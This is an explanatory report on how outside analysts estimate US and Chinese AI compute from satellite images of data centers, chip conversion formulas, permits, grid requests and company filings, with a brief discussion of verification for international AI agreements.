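# What Open Sources Reveal About National AI Standing, and What Verification Would Add

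## What does national AI standing mean, and what counts as evidence of it?

National AI standing is how a country compares with its rivals in computing capacity, models, methods and skilled people. No government publishes a full account of its own standing. Research groups, journalists and other governments estimate it from outside, using satellite images, building permits, company accounts, customs records, smuggling prosecutions, test scores and the careers of researchers. Most of this work concerns the United States and China, which are far ahead of every other country according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Interest in the estimates comes partly from American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and partly from proposals for an international agreement on AI. A state that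 signed one would want to check on its rival and to know how much the rival could learn about it.

### The parts of standing

A country can lead in one part of AI and trail in another. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, divides the industry into eight layers and compares China with the G7 economies and their partners in each. It rates China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. It rates the G7 group dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and slightly ahead in connectivity. It rates the two sides level in AI models. Combining these eight ratings into a single ranking would require deciding how much each layer counts, and that would depend on what the ranking was for.

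Assessing the narrower question of who can build and run the most capable AI systems means looking at the chips a country's organizations own and those they can use, the models they have released and those they keep internal, their methods, their people, and their capacity to expand.

Counts of owned chips and usable chips differ because companies rent computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a dataset on the compute that leading developers use, which Epoch keeps separate from its ownership figures. It notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute through long-term cloud contracts. Companies also rent chips abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that chips Chinese firms use remotely in foreign data centers make up more than a third of its total for China. A count of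 usable chips includes these remote chips, which a count of chips located in China would miss, but a foreign government could order the provider to cut off access to them.

Models divide similarly into released and internal ones. Outsiders can query or download a released model and test it. An internal model is one that its developer uses or tests but has not released, and outsiders usually learn of it only when the developer chooses to disclose it. Tests of released models therefore show the least that a country's developers can do. Any outside judgment of parity, including the one by Goujon and colleagues, must rely on the systems that outsiders can see.

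Methods are the techniques developers use to select data, arrange training, and correct the resulting model. Better methods produce a more capable model with the same chips. Because methods are contained in code, internal documents, and engineers' knowledge, a country's methods are hard to separate from its people, and researchers who change employers take some methods with them.

Capacity to expand is what a country can add over the next few years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, run by China's leading AI chip designer, Huawei, will increase its computing capacity by about three-quarters between August 2026 and early 2028. At the national level, the limits are further up the supply chain, in the production of chips and their memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as its American competitor Nvidia in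 2026, and identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, as the main bottleneck. China can use its lead in energy to expand only as fast as Chinese firms can get chips.

### Why compute is the easiest part to measure

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. AI compute is the total processing capacity of such chips.

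Developers use these chips for two main jobs. In training, the chips process a huge amount of data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Serving, which engineers usually call inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. The same chip can often do either job, but the two need different connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one set of parameters and must keep exchanging their adjustments. For serving, a small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and send out little more than text.

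Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, base a proposal on this difference. Inspectors would let a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves, but would limit the group's outside connection to a bandwidth that is enough for text and too low for training updates. The difference may shrink, because Scher and Thiergart also expect advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, to let separate data centers act as one. Either way, a chip count shows how many chips there are but not what they are being used for.

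Outsiders still measure compute better than other parts of national AI standing, because chips leave the kinds of evidence that a new training technique does not. Scher and Thiergart call chips the "fundamental substrate" of AI development and point to a narrow supply chain that governments could monitor. The chips are expensive, few companies design them, and several of those companies report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers in satellite images by the cooling equipment, backup generators and substations that the chips need.

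Analysts risk treating what they can count, such as chips, as the whole of a country's AI standing. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, yet Goujon and colleagues rate the two countries' models as equal. Both findings can be true because some of the extra American compute goes into serving far more customers, some may go into internal models that outsiders cannot test, and good methods may let Chinese developers get more from less compute. Analysts therefore cannot infer the quality of a country's models from its chip count alone.

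### The H100-equivalent

Countries own different mixtures of chips, so a plain count of units misleads. Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, written H100e. One H100e is the rated speed of a single Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, picks as the yardstick because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The formula is:

H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

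"8-bit" means the chip stores each number using eight binary digits. Using fewer digits makes calculations faster but less precise, and to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. The divisor is half of the 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on Nvidia's data sheet because that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Frontier training runs generally don't use sparsity.

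Nvidia's newer B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e and Huawei's Ascend 910C to about 0.76. A hundred thousand B200s therefore amount to 250,000 H100e, and Huawei would have to deliver roughly 330,000 Ascends to match them, since 100,000 Ascends amount to only 76,000 H100e. The same formula works for whole sites. The hardware at Horinger has an estimated peak of 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives about 81,000 H100e.

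The Ascend figure is less certain than it looks because Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for the 910C. Epoch AI assumes that the 8-bit rate is about double the chip's 16-bit rating of 780 to 800 trillion operations per second, which yields 1,500 to 1,600 trillion, or 0.76 to 0.81 H100e.

A larger problem is that the H100e compares chips by their rated speeds. A chip falls short of its rating when it has to wait for data from its memory or runs poor software. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with export controls, has little arithmetic power and scores only about 0.15 H100e. But it has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 at serving models. Since Chinese firms bought H20s in large numbers, a total in H100e probably understates how many users China's chips can serve. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an alternative,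 the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The H100e remains a reasonable first measure of training capacity, and nearly all the national estimates use it.

### Reading a 90% interval

Careful estimators give a range with their figures. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value, usually with about a 5% chance that the value lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above. For example, Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centers covers 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The central figure is closer to the bottom of the range, which is common when an estimator multiplies several uncertain quantities, because multiplying a figure by 1.5 changes it more than dividing it by 1.5. In most of the intervals in Epoch AI's chip sales data,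 the top is about twice the bottom. A central estimate of one million chips would then have a range of roughly 670,000 to 1.5 million.

An interval expresses only the uncertainty that remains after the estimator has chosen which evidence to believe. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 Ascend chips. If all of them were 910Cs, the most generous conversion would give about 160,000 H100e, which is less than a third of Epoch's central figure and far below its range. Epoch set the official number aside because it may cover only chips made entirely within China, and because the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis had published a much more detailed count. That choice seems sound, but a reader who saw only the interval would not know that a much lower official estimate existed.

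### Open-source intelligence, national technical means and verification

All the estimates so far are open-source intelligence (unrelated to open-source software). *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, defines this as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information". Commercially available information covers a lot, including sharp satellite photographs that anyone with a budget can now buy.

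In arms control, national technical means are the satellites and sensors a state uses to watch another state without its help. Under the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement on nuclear missiles, reproduced by the nuclear security organization NTI, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to check compliance by these means, not to interfere with the other's, and not to impede them by deliberate concealment. Governments rarely publish what these systems detect, and they also have spies and intercepted messages, so open-source estimates are a minimum for what a rival government could know. How much more a government knows is secret, and ChinaTalk could only express the hope that Washington privately keeps a better count of China's chips than the public one.

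Scher and Thiergart define verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification can rest on satellites alone, but it usually involves cooperation from the state under examination. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, nuclear treaties since the 1980s have added data exchanges and on-site inspections to national technical means. For AI, Scher and Thiergart consider three things a state might want to confirm: where a rival's chips are, that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and that the results of a model's safety tests come from the right model. All three concern compliance rather than standing, since a state could fully comply with a limit on training runs while being well ahead of its rival or well behind.

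### Three questions about secrecy

The question of whether secrecy about AI standing "is lost" combines three questions: who is ahead, by how much, and what the rival is doing now. Each requires different evidence, and the answers go out of date at different speeds.

Rough figures can settle who is ahead in compute, but not by how much. ChinaTalk's central estimate for China is 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, against a cumulative world total of about 20 million. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the total. But the top is more than two and a half times the bottom, and ChinaTalk says the answer is "unknowable for any tight ranges". An official deciding whether export controls work, or what ceiling on compute to propose in a treaty, would want a much narrower range.

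Knowing what a rival is doing now requires recent evidence of a different kind. At Horinger, Epoch AI estimated 41,000 H100e from images taken in May 2026 and 81,000 from images taken in August, after another building had started up, so even a site's size can roughly double between observations. The images can't show whether the chips are training a new model, serving customers or standing half idle. Epoch AI reports that the arrangements over who uses a data center, and how much of it, are often secret too.

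States have reasons to keep all three answers uncertain. A leading country may want to prevent others from copying its methods, or to avoid alarming a rival into spending more. A country that is behind may fear that showing weakness would hurt it in negotiations, and a buyer of smuggled chips has a supply route to protect. Companies also withhold information. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say.

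For a negotiator, the risk of accepting inspections depends on what is still hidden. If a rival has already worked out the size of a data center from satellite images, letting inspectors confirm the number of chips adds little risk. Letting them establish what those chips are computing could be much riskier, because a check thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose the methods a state most wants to protect.

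## What do satellite images show about a data center?

Satellite images of a data center show the roof, the machinery around it and how both change from month to month, but not the chips. To estimate a figure such as Horinger's 81,000 H100e, an analyst must work out how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, convert that into electrical power, and then judge which chips the power is feeding. The cooling estimate comes mostly from the images, but they offer hardly any evidence about which chips are inside.

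Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the fullest public account of how to do this. The Federation of American Scientists, which also uses satellite images to study nuclear sites, has published a guide, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, that covers reading the images in more detail but omits the calculations. The two sources are not independent, because the analyst who wrote the guide previously worked on Epoch's database of AI data centers.

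### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually starts with leads from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then searches satellite images. A New York Times report alerted it to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Once its researchers knew the county, they scanned images of it for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings and matched them with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Epoch AI also finds some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

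The Federation of American Scientists doubts that an analyst could find a data center from images alone if nobody has reported its location, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch's successes are consistent with this, since in both cases the researchers already had a county or a business park to search, and in Mississippi they also knew what the company's buildings looked like. A site that had left no trace in the press or in public records would be much harder to find.

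From above, a data center is easy to confuse with a warehouse or factory, so Epoch AI looks for its cooling units, generators and substation together. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. They sit on the roof or around the building because AI chips produce more heat than indoor equipment can usually handle. The generators, mostly diesel, form a row along one side. An American substation looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China a building often encloses the substation and only the cables show.

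The Federation of American Scientists adds some ways to avoid misreading the images. A huge building with only trucks and loading bays at its edges is probably a warehouse. Generators can look like cooling units but have no fans. A substation next to a data center may serve someone else.

How much of this an analyst can see depends on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The Federation's guide recommends 50 centimeters or better for recognizing the main features. The power estimate depends on counting the fans on cooling units, and the small fans on some units show up only at about 30 centimeters. Recent images that sharp cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and clouds can obscure the site.

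### Dating the construction

Coarser images are enough to track construction. The European Sentinel-2 satellites take free images at ten-meter resolution, and they take them frequently enough to show roughly when a builder cleared the land and put on the roofs.

Satellite images can correct a company's own account of its progress. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" of its new site at Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from April 3, in which large parts of the foundations were still missing. The apparent steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. It had first promised to open the site in the third quarter of 2025, and by April it had moved the date for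 the initial phase to December 2026.

The start of operation is harder to date than the end of construction, because little changes on the outside when the servers come on. According to Epoch AI's database entry *Google Omaha*, the first building at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska was operational by April 2024. By then, the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five. Epoch AI inferred the date from how long such work normally takes, since nobody saw the building start up.

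Heat would be better evidence. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite that records heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects warm roofs, chillers and substations to be visible at that resolution, though it lists this as a subject for future research.

### From cooling equipment to electrical power

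Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the operator has to remove the heat or shut the chip down. The cooling equipment therefore gives a rough measure of how much computing hardware a building can support. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity closely follows its type, the number and width of its fans and the floor space it covers. An analyst can read all of these from a sharp image. The next step is:

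IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is a number slightly above 1 that accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting add to the heat from computers. Epoch multiplies the IT power by a second ratio, the peak power usage effectiveness, to get the power needs of the whole facility. It normally assumes a ratio of 1.2 at sites run by giants such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 elsewhere.

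Epoch AI's model for estimating cooling capacity from images can be checked against a permit document for Google's Omaha campus. In an image of one building there, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit document lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit figure comes to 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

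However, an outsider can measure the cooling capacity almost perfectly and still be unsure how much of it the computers need. The permit confirms only the capacity. Epoch AI lists each Omaha building at 79 MW of IT power, but the formula alone would give a higher figure. The cooling overhead has to lie between 1 and the peak power ratio, which for Google is normally 1.2, so towers with 210.5 MW of capacity would imply at least 175 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's figure must draw on something else, perhaps an allowance for spare towers.

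Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, and an image doesn't show fan speed. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. When it compared the model's results with other figures, such as IT power estimates based on a known number of chips, the results fell between 77% and 118% of those figures. This test slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned the model on the same reference data after seeing larger errors at first. For estimates of IT power in general, Epoch claims only that about 80% fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 MW, there is about an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW.

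Bigger errors come from misreading the equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove less heat per fan because they blow air over a coil instead of evaporating water. The absurd result revealed the mistake, but a misreading that produced a believable number might have gone unnoticed.

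Epoch AI's cooling model excludes Amazon's standard data center design because it has no obvious fans outside, yet one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become rarer as chips pack more power into less space. The exclusion still matters because Amazon is such a large owner of data centers. The campus it built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana ranks first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with about 1,037 MW of IT power.

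### From electrical power to chips

Once it has the IT power, Epoch AI divides by what each chip needs:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch combines the two into a single factor of 1.74, which it takes from the specifications of an Nvidia server. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would then need 1,740 watts in all, and a building with 100 MW could run about 57,000 such chips.

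The formula requires knowing the type of chip, which satellite images give almost no help in identifying. In late 2024, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The cooling model partly resolves the difficulty with power, but not with chip type. Unless a company has said which chips it installed, Epoch AI assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

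At Omaha, each building's estimated compute depends heavily on its chips. The three finished buildings have the same estimated IT power, 79 MW each, but Epoch AI credits the first with 40,000 H100e, the second with 48,000, and the third, which it thinks opened in June 2026, with 111,000. The estimate for the third is almost three times that for the first because Google was buying better chips by then.

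Chinese sites are harder to assess because their owners may have a mix of Huawei chips, Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, and smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, an entry from July 2026, puts a data center in Hebei province at 169 MW of IT power, about the same as the 170 MW now running at Horinger. But its estimated computing power is only 32,000 H100e, compared with Horinger's 81,000, because Epoch assumes that Alibaba filled it with H20s, the Nvidia chips with little arithmetic power. A month earlier, an Epoch AI table listed Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e. The newest image in the July entry dates from December 2025, so the fourfold cut came from changed assumptions or a new reading of old images.

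### Huawei's campus at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate for a Chinese site. With the paper and the site's entry in the database, a reader can follow each step of the estimate and see where it stops relying on satellite images.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Select the AI buildings | Two in the West zone, two in the South zone | Images, and the assumption that AI buildings have dense visible cooling |
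| Estimate IT power | 286 MW | Cooling units in the images, with capacities from the model |
| Identify the buildings in operation | Three of the four | Images of moving fans, water vapor and finished grounds |
| Allow for empty racks | 170 MW in the three buildings | A reported occupancy rate for the wider district |
| Infer the chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Estimates of Huawei's sales, and an assumed delay of four months |
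| Convert to a common unit | 81,000 H100e | Huawei's disclosures, and an assumed 8-bit speed |

After demolishing villages, builders began clearing land for the campus's three zones in October 2023. All three contain nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye leave out the North zone because it has far fewer cooling towers. In their August 2026 image of two buildings there, one has three towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and the other has no visible cooling equipment. Nothing had changed for at least six months. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so buildings with so little cooling probably hold ordinary computers. This is somewhat uncertain, because the Amazon design shows that a building can run AI chips without visible fans. But Huawei put dense cooling on otherwise similar buildings in the other two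 zones, and it would be odd to cool the same kind of hardware so differently on one campus.

Visible cooling shows that a building can support AI chips, but not that it contains them. For evidence of the chips, Cottier and Bye use Huawei's own documents, which describe the campus as equipped with "hypernode" servers, designed mainly for training and running large models. They infer that a large part of the campus is for AI, but say it probably has many kinds of users.

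Satellite images can also show whether a building is operating. In some images, the fans on the cooling towers have colored "ghosts", which mean that the fans are turning. The satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color. Another image shows what seems to be water vapor above a tower. Epoch AI used such signs to date the start of the first building to June 2025, the second to May 2026 and the third to August 2026. In March 2026 the second building already had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no vapor was visible, so Epoch did not yet count it as operating.

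The fourth building had shown no sign of operating by November. A local government notice reported that the building had passed a completion filing around September 23. Epoch AI allows three more months to install the servers, which would put the opening in late December and raise the campus's computing capacity to about 104,000 H100e.

Turning fans show that a building is removing heat, but not how full the building's racks are. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. This reduces 286 MW of capacity to 216 MW of expected use in the four buildings, or 170 MW in the three that are running. The images don't confirm the percentage, and Huawei's buildings may differ from the district average. If their racks were full, the same method would give about 107,000 H100e instead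 of 81,000.

Cottier and Bye infer the chip types from sales figures. They estimate what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened, and assume that Huawei filled its own data center with the same products. This gives mostly 910C chips and some older 910Bs for the first building, and only 910Cs for the others. The resulting total is 113,000 chips, which at 170 MW is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for the rest of the data center. The 105,000 910Cs, at 0.76 H100e each, contribute almost 80,000 of the 81,000 H100e.

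To check whether the result is plausible, Cottier and Bye compare it with Huawei's sales of the 910C, which they estimate at 907,000 chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger would account for 11% of those sales, a believable share for one of the company's largest sites. The check is weak, though, because half or double that share would also have been believable.

The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, almost a factor of four. Only part of that spread comes from the cooling model. The model is within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, so if its errors follow a bell curve in percentage terms, it is within a factor of about 1.54 in 90%. Errors in power alone would then give a range of roughly 53,000 to 125,000 H100e. The rest of the spread has to come from the later steps, in which Epoch judges how full the racks are and what is in them.

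### The comparison with Colossus 2

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. One is at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates its computing capacity at 123,000 H100e, 50% more than Horinger's. The estimates for each site are uncertain enough that their order could easily be wrong.

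The gap is much larger with the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 1,112,000 H100e according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger's 81,000 is about 7% of that. The share would be 3% at the bottom of Horinger's interval and 13% at the top. No plausible error in the cooling model or the occupancy rate would make the two sites close in computing capacity.

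The fourteenfold difference in computing is the product of differences in power and chip efficiency. Colossus 2 has about 5.6 times as much IT power in use, 946 MW compared with 170 MW. It also gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt, because its Nvidia chips are more efficient than Huawei's. China's abundant electricity could help Huawei narrow the power gap, but narrowing the efficiency gap would require better chips.

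The American figure is also more reliable, because the chip count came from the company. SpaceX's S-1, the document a firm files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, lists about 110,000 Nvidia processors in the first cluster at the site, 110,000 in the second and at least 220,000 in the next phase. Epoch AI used images to judge whether SpaceX had carried out the last expansion on time. It found enough cooling equipment for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generating capacity for about 900 MW, close to what the filing implied. Images are most useful for checking a specific claim like this. Huawei has published no such count for Horinger, so the estimate there has to start from the images.

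### Unknown users and missing sites

Even a correct estimate of a site's chips doesn't show who is using them. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, an older data center in Memphis with an estimated 276,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all of the site's computing capacity. A satellite image from June 15 shows some new solar panels beside the building, but Epoch AI otherwise noted no major changes since February. Nothing an analyst could see showed that one of the world's biggest concentrations of AI chips had passed to a different developer. The change is known because the companies announced the deal. At Ulanqab, Epoch AI can say only that the chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the Chinese company behind TikTok.

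Epoch AI also warns that its figures show how much power a site can draw, which may often be more than it does draw. A large site does not necessarily host one large training run, since operators can divide a data center among many users and jobs.

The database also leaves out sites that nobody has examined, though it has grown quickly. It began in November 2025 with 13 American data centers, which held about 15% of the AI compute that chip companies had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The December estimate is only slightly higher, at 46%, and its 90% interval means that between about 20% and 70% of the world's AI compute may be outside the database.

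The interval is wide because of how Epoch AI calculates coverage. Satellite images don't reveal the world's total compute, so Epoch divides the compute at its sites by a total from its chip sales data, and an error in either number changes the result. The two datasets also partly depend on each other. For example, Epoch uses its data center data to infer how many chips SpaceX's AI business owns, and uses owners' chip purchases to infer how many chips many other data centers contain. To avoid circular reasoning, it bases the second kind of estimate only on ownership data that doesn't come from the data centers.

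The missing compute is skewed toward older and smaller data centers, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Together, these older and smaller sites can hold a lot of compute, and a small one may occupy part of an existing office or industrial building with none of the usual signs outside.

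*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) introduces a commercial database from the research firm SemiAnalysis that maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds, with a combined capacity of over 24 GW. The paper also reports that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. Horinger is large, but it would account for only about 3% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to China. Even a perfect count at Horinger would therefore reveal little about the national total, and repeating the work site by site would tend to miss the smaller buildings that hold part of it.

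## What do permits, power deals and spending commitments show about future capacity?

Satellite images show what a developer has already built. Permits, grid requests and contracts usually come earlier, because a developer has to arrange power, money and official approval before the first chips arrive. In the United States, many of these records are public, and they typically indicate capacity one to three years ahead. For example, *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, December 2026) reported an application for 4 GW of fuel cells to power a planned computing center at Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in Texas. That is more than four times the IT power now in use at Colossus 2.

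Many such plans change or fail. Epoch AI adds a planned data center to its database only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion, which in practice limits its forecasts to the next two or three years.

### Air-quality permits

American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, so an analyst can calculate the site's total backup power. The application may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Operators often buy enough backup to cover a site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that some buy much less, and that this is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. A generator count can therefore lead an analyst to underestimate a site's size.

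Permits for gas plants that supply a site's main power can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's planned campus in Shackelford County, Texas, first had a permit for 210 gas engines with 709 MW of capacity. In November 2026 the state replaced it with one for 620 engines and 2,582 MW (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*). Epoch AI expects the finished campus to need about 2 GW. The first permit covered roughly a third of that, and the second exceeds it by more than a quarter, probably because a site that makes its own power needs spare engines.

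The pace of approvals can also reflect politics. Cleanview, the company Thomas writes for, checks the Texas permit database every day and saw no approvals of gas plants for data centers for almost two months in the fall of 2026. The governor had ordered a pause, and when it ended, the state approved 2.9 GW within days (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*). Someone who saw only the permit counts might have thought demand had collapsed and then recovered.

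Some equipment never appears in a public notice. The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026) reports that regulators have let data centers start up hundreds of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review.

### Requests to connect to the grid

A developer that wants grid power asks the utility for a connection of a certain size. Large customers in Texas had requested 438 GW by June 2026, almost 90% of it for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By August the estimated total was 474 GW, more than five times the record demand on the state's main grid.

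Most of these requests will probably never become data centers, since a developer can ask for connections in several places and build in only one. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had requests for 293 GW from data centers at the end of September, though its system had never carried more than 33.3 GW. Oncor submitted 45 GW of requests to a new state process for classifying large customers. The grid operator, ERCOT, conditionally classified 24 GW of this as base load. That included 10 GW that already had power, equal to about 3% of what data centers had requested.

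Power plants have a longer track record in grid connection queues than data centers do. Of the plants that applied to connect to American grids between 2000 and 2020, developers have built only 13%, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by Nexithon Technologies. The share of data centers that get built may be higher or lower, but the total queue is a poor forecast of what will be built.

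Texas is now trying to remove the weaker projects. Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that the governor ordered the audit in August, and that projects that do not disclose their owners and finances could lose access to the grid. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December. It should give state officials a much better idea of which projects are real, and outsiders too if Texas publishes the results.

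### Power contracts, leases and tax agreements

In a power purchase contract, a company agrees to buy electricity from a specific plant, often for many years. The contract lists a term and a capacity, but the capacity is the plant's, not the data center's. *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* (Patel, 2026) reports that Google's Meitner Energy Center in Texas will combine a data center with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas power. Wind and solar plants usually produce much less than their rated capacity, and batteries only supply power they have stored. The data center could therefore use far less than 1 GW.

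A lease can show more precisely where future capacity will be, how large it will be, who will use it and when. TeraWulf, a data center company, disclosed a twenty-year lease of about 401 MW at a campus in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. The tenant is Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors.

Capacity figures in megawatts can be hard to compare because some companies report IT power and others report power for the whole facility. The developer of the Shackelford campus lists it at 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts to about 2 GW in total. Comparing the IT figure with another site's total would understate Shackelford's size by about 30%.

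Local governments often give data center developers a tax reduction in return for investment. Epoch AI has used one such agreement to study a data center called Goodnight. An investment figure is hard to convert into computing capacity unless the document specifies what the money will buy. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. A promise to invest $12 billion could therefore mean a full gigawatt without the chips or about a third of a gigawatt with them. The reported $24 billion cost of the Starbase project is similarly ambiguous. It would pay for only about 0.8 GW at Epoch's typical price of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, but SpaceX applied for 4 GW of fuel cells. The $24 billion may cover only a first phase, or leave out the chips.

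State construction filings are a better source for dates. A Texas filing lists a completion date of May 11, 2028 for the tenth and last building at Shackelford. Epoch AI adds six months for installing and testing equipment, so it expects the building to start operating in November 2028.

### Commitments in securities filings

Anthropic's filings to sell shares to the public contain some of the largest figures. On November 2, 2026, the company disclosed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion.

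Much of this spending is many years away. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest, about half the total, falls between 2031 and 2045.

A simple conversion of Anthropic's spending commitments into gigawatts is very unreliable. Dividing the $895.4 billion total by Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt gives about 24 GW, but Epoch's figure is the cost of building and equipping a data center once, while Anthropic's total includes many years of rent. In its agreement with Amazon, Anthropic committed over $100 billion across ten years for up to 5 GW, or roughly $20 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the same total would pay for about 45 GW. Individual contracts are more useful where they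 state a capacity and a date. For example, Anthropic expects nearly 1 GW from Amazon by the end of 2026.

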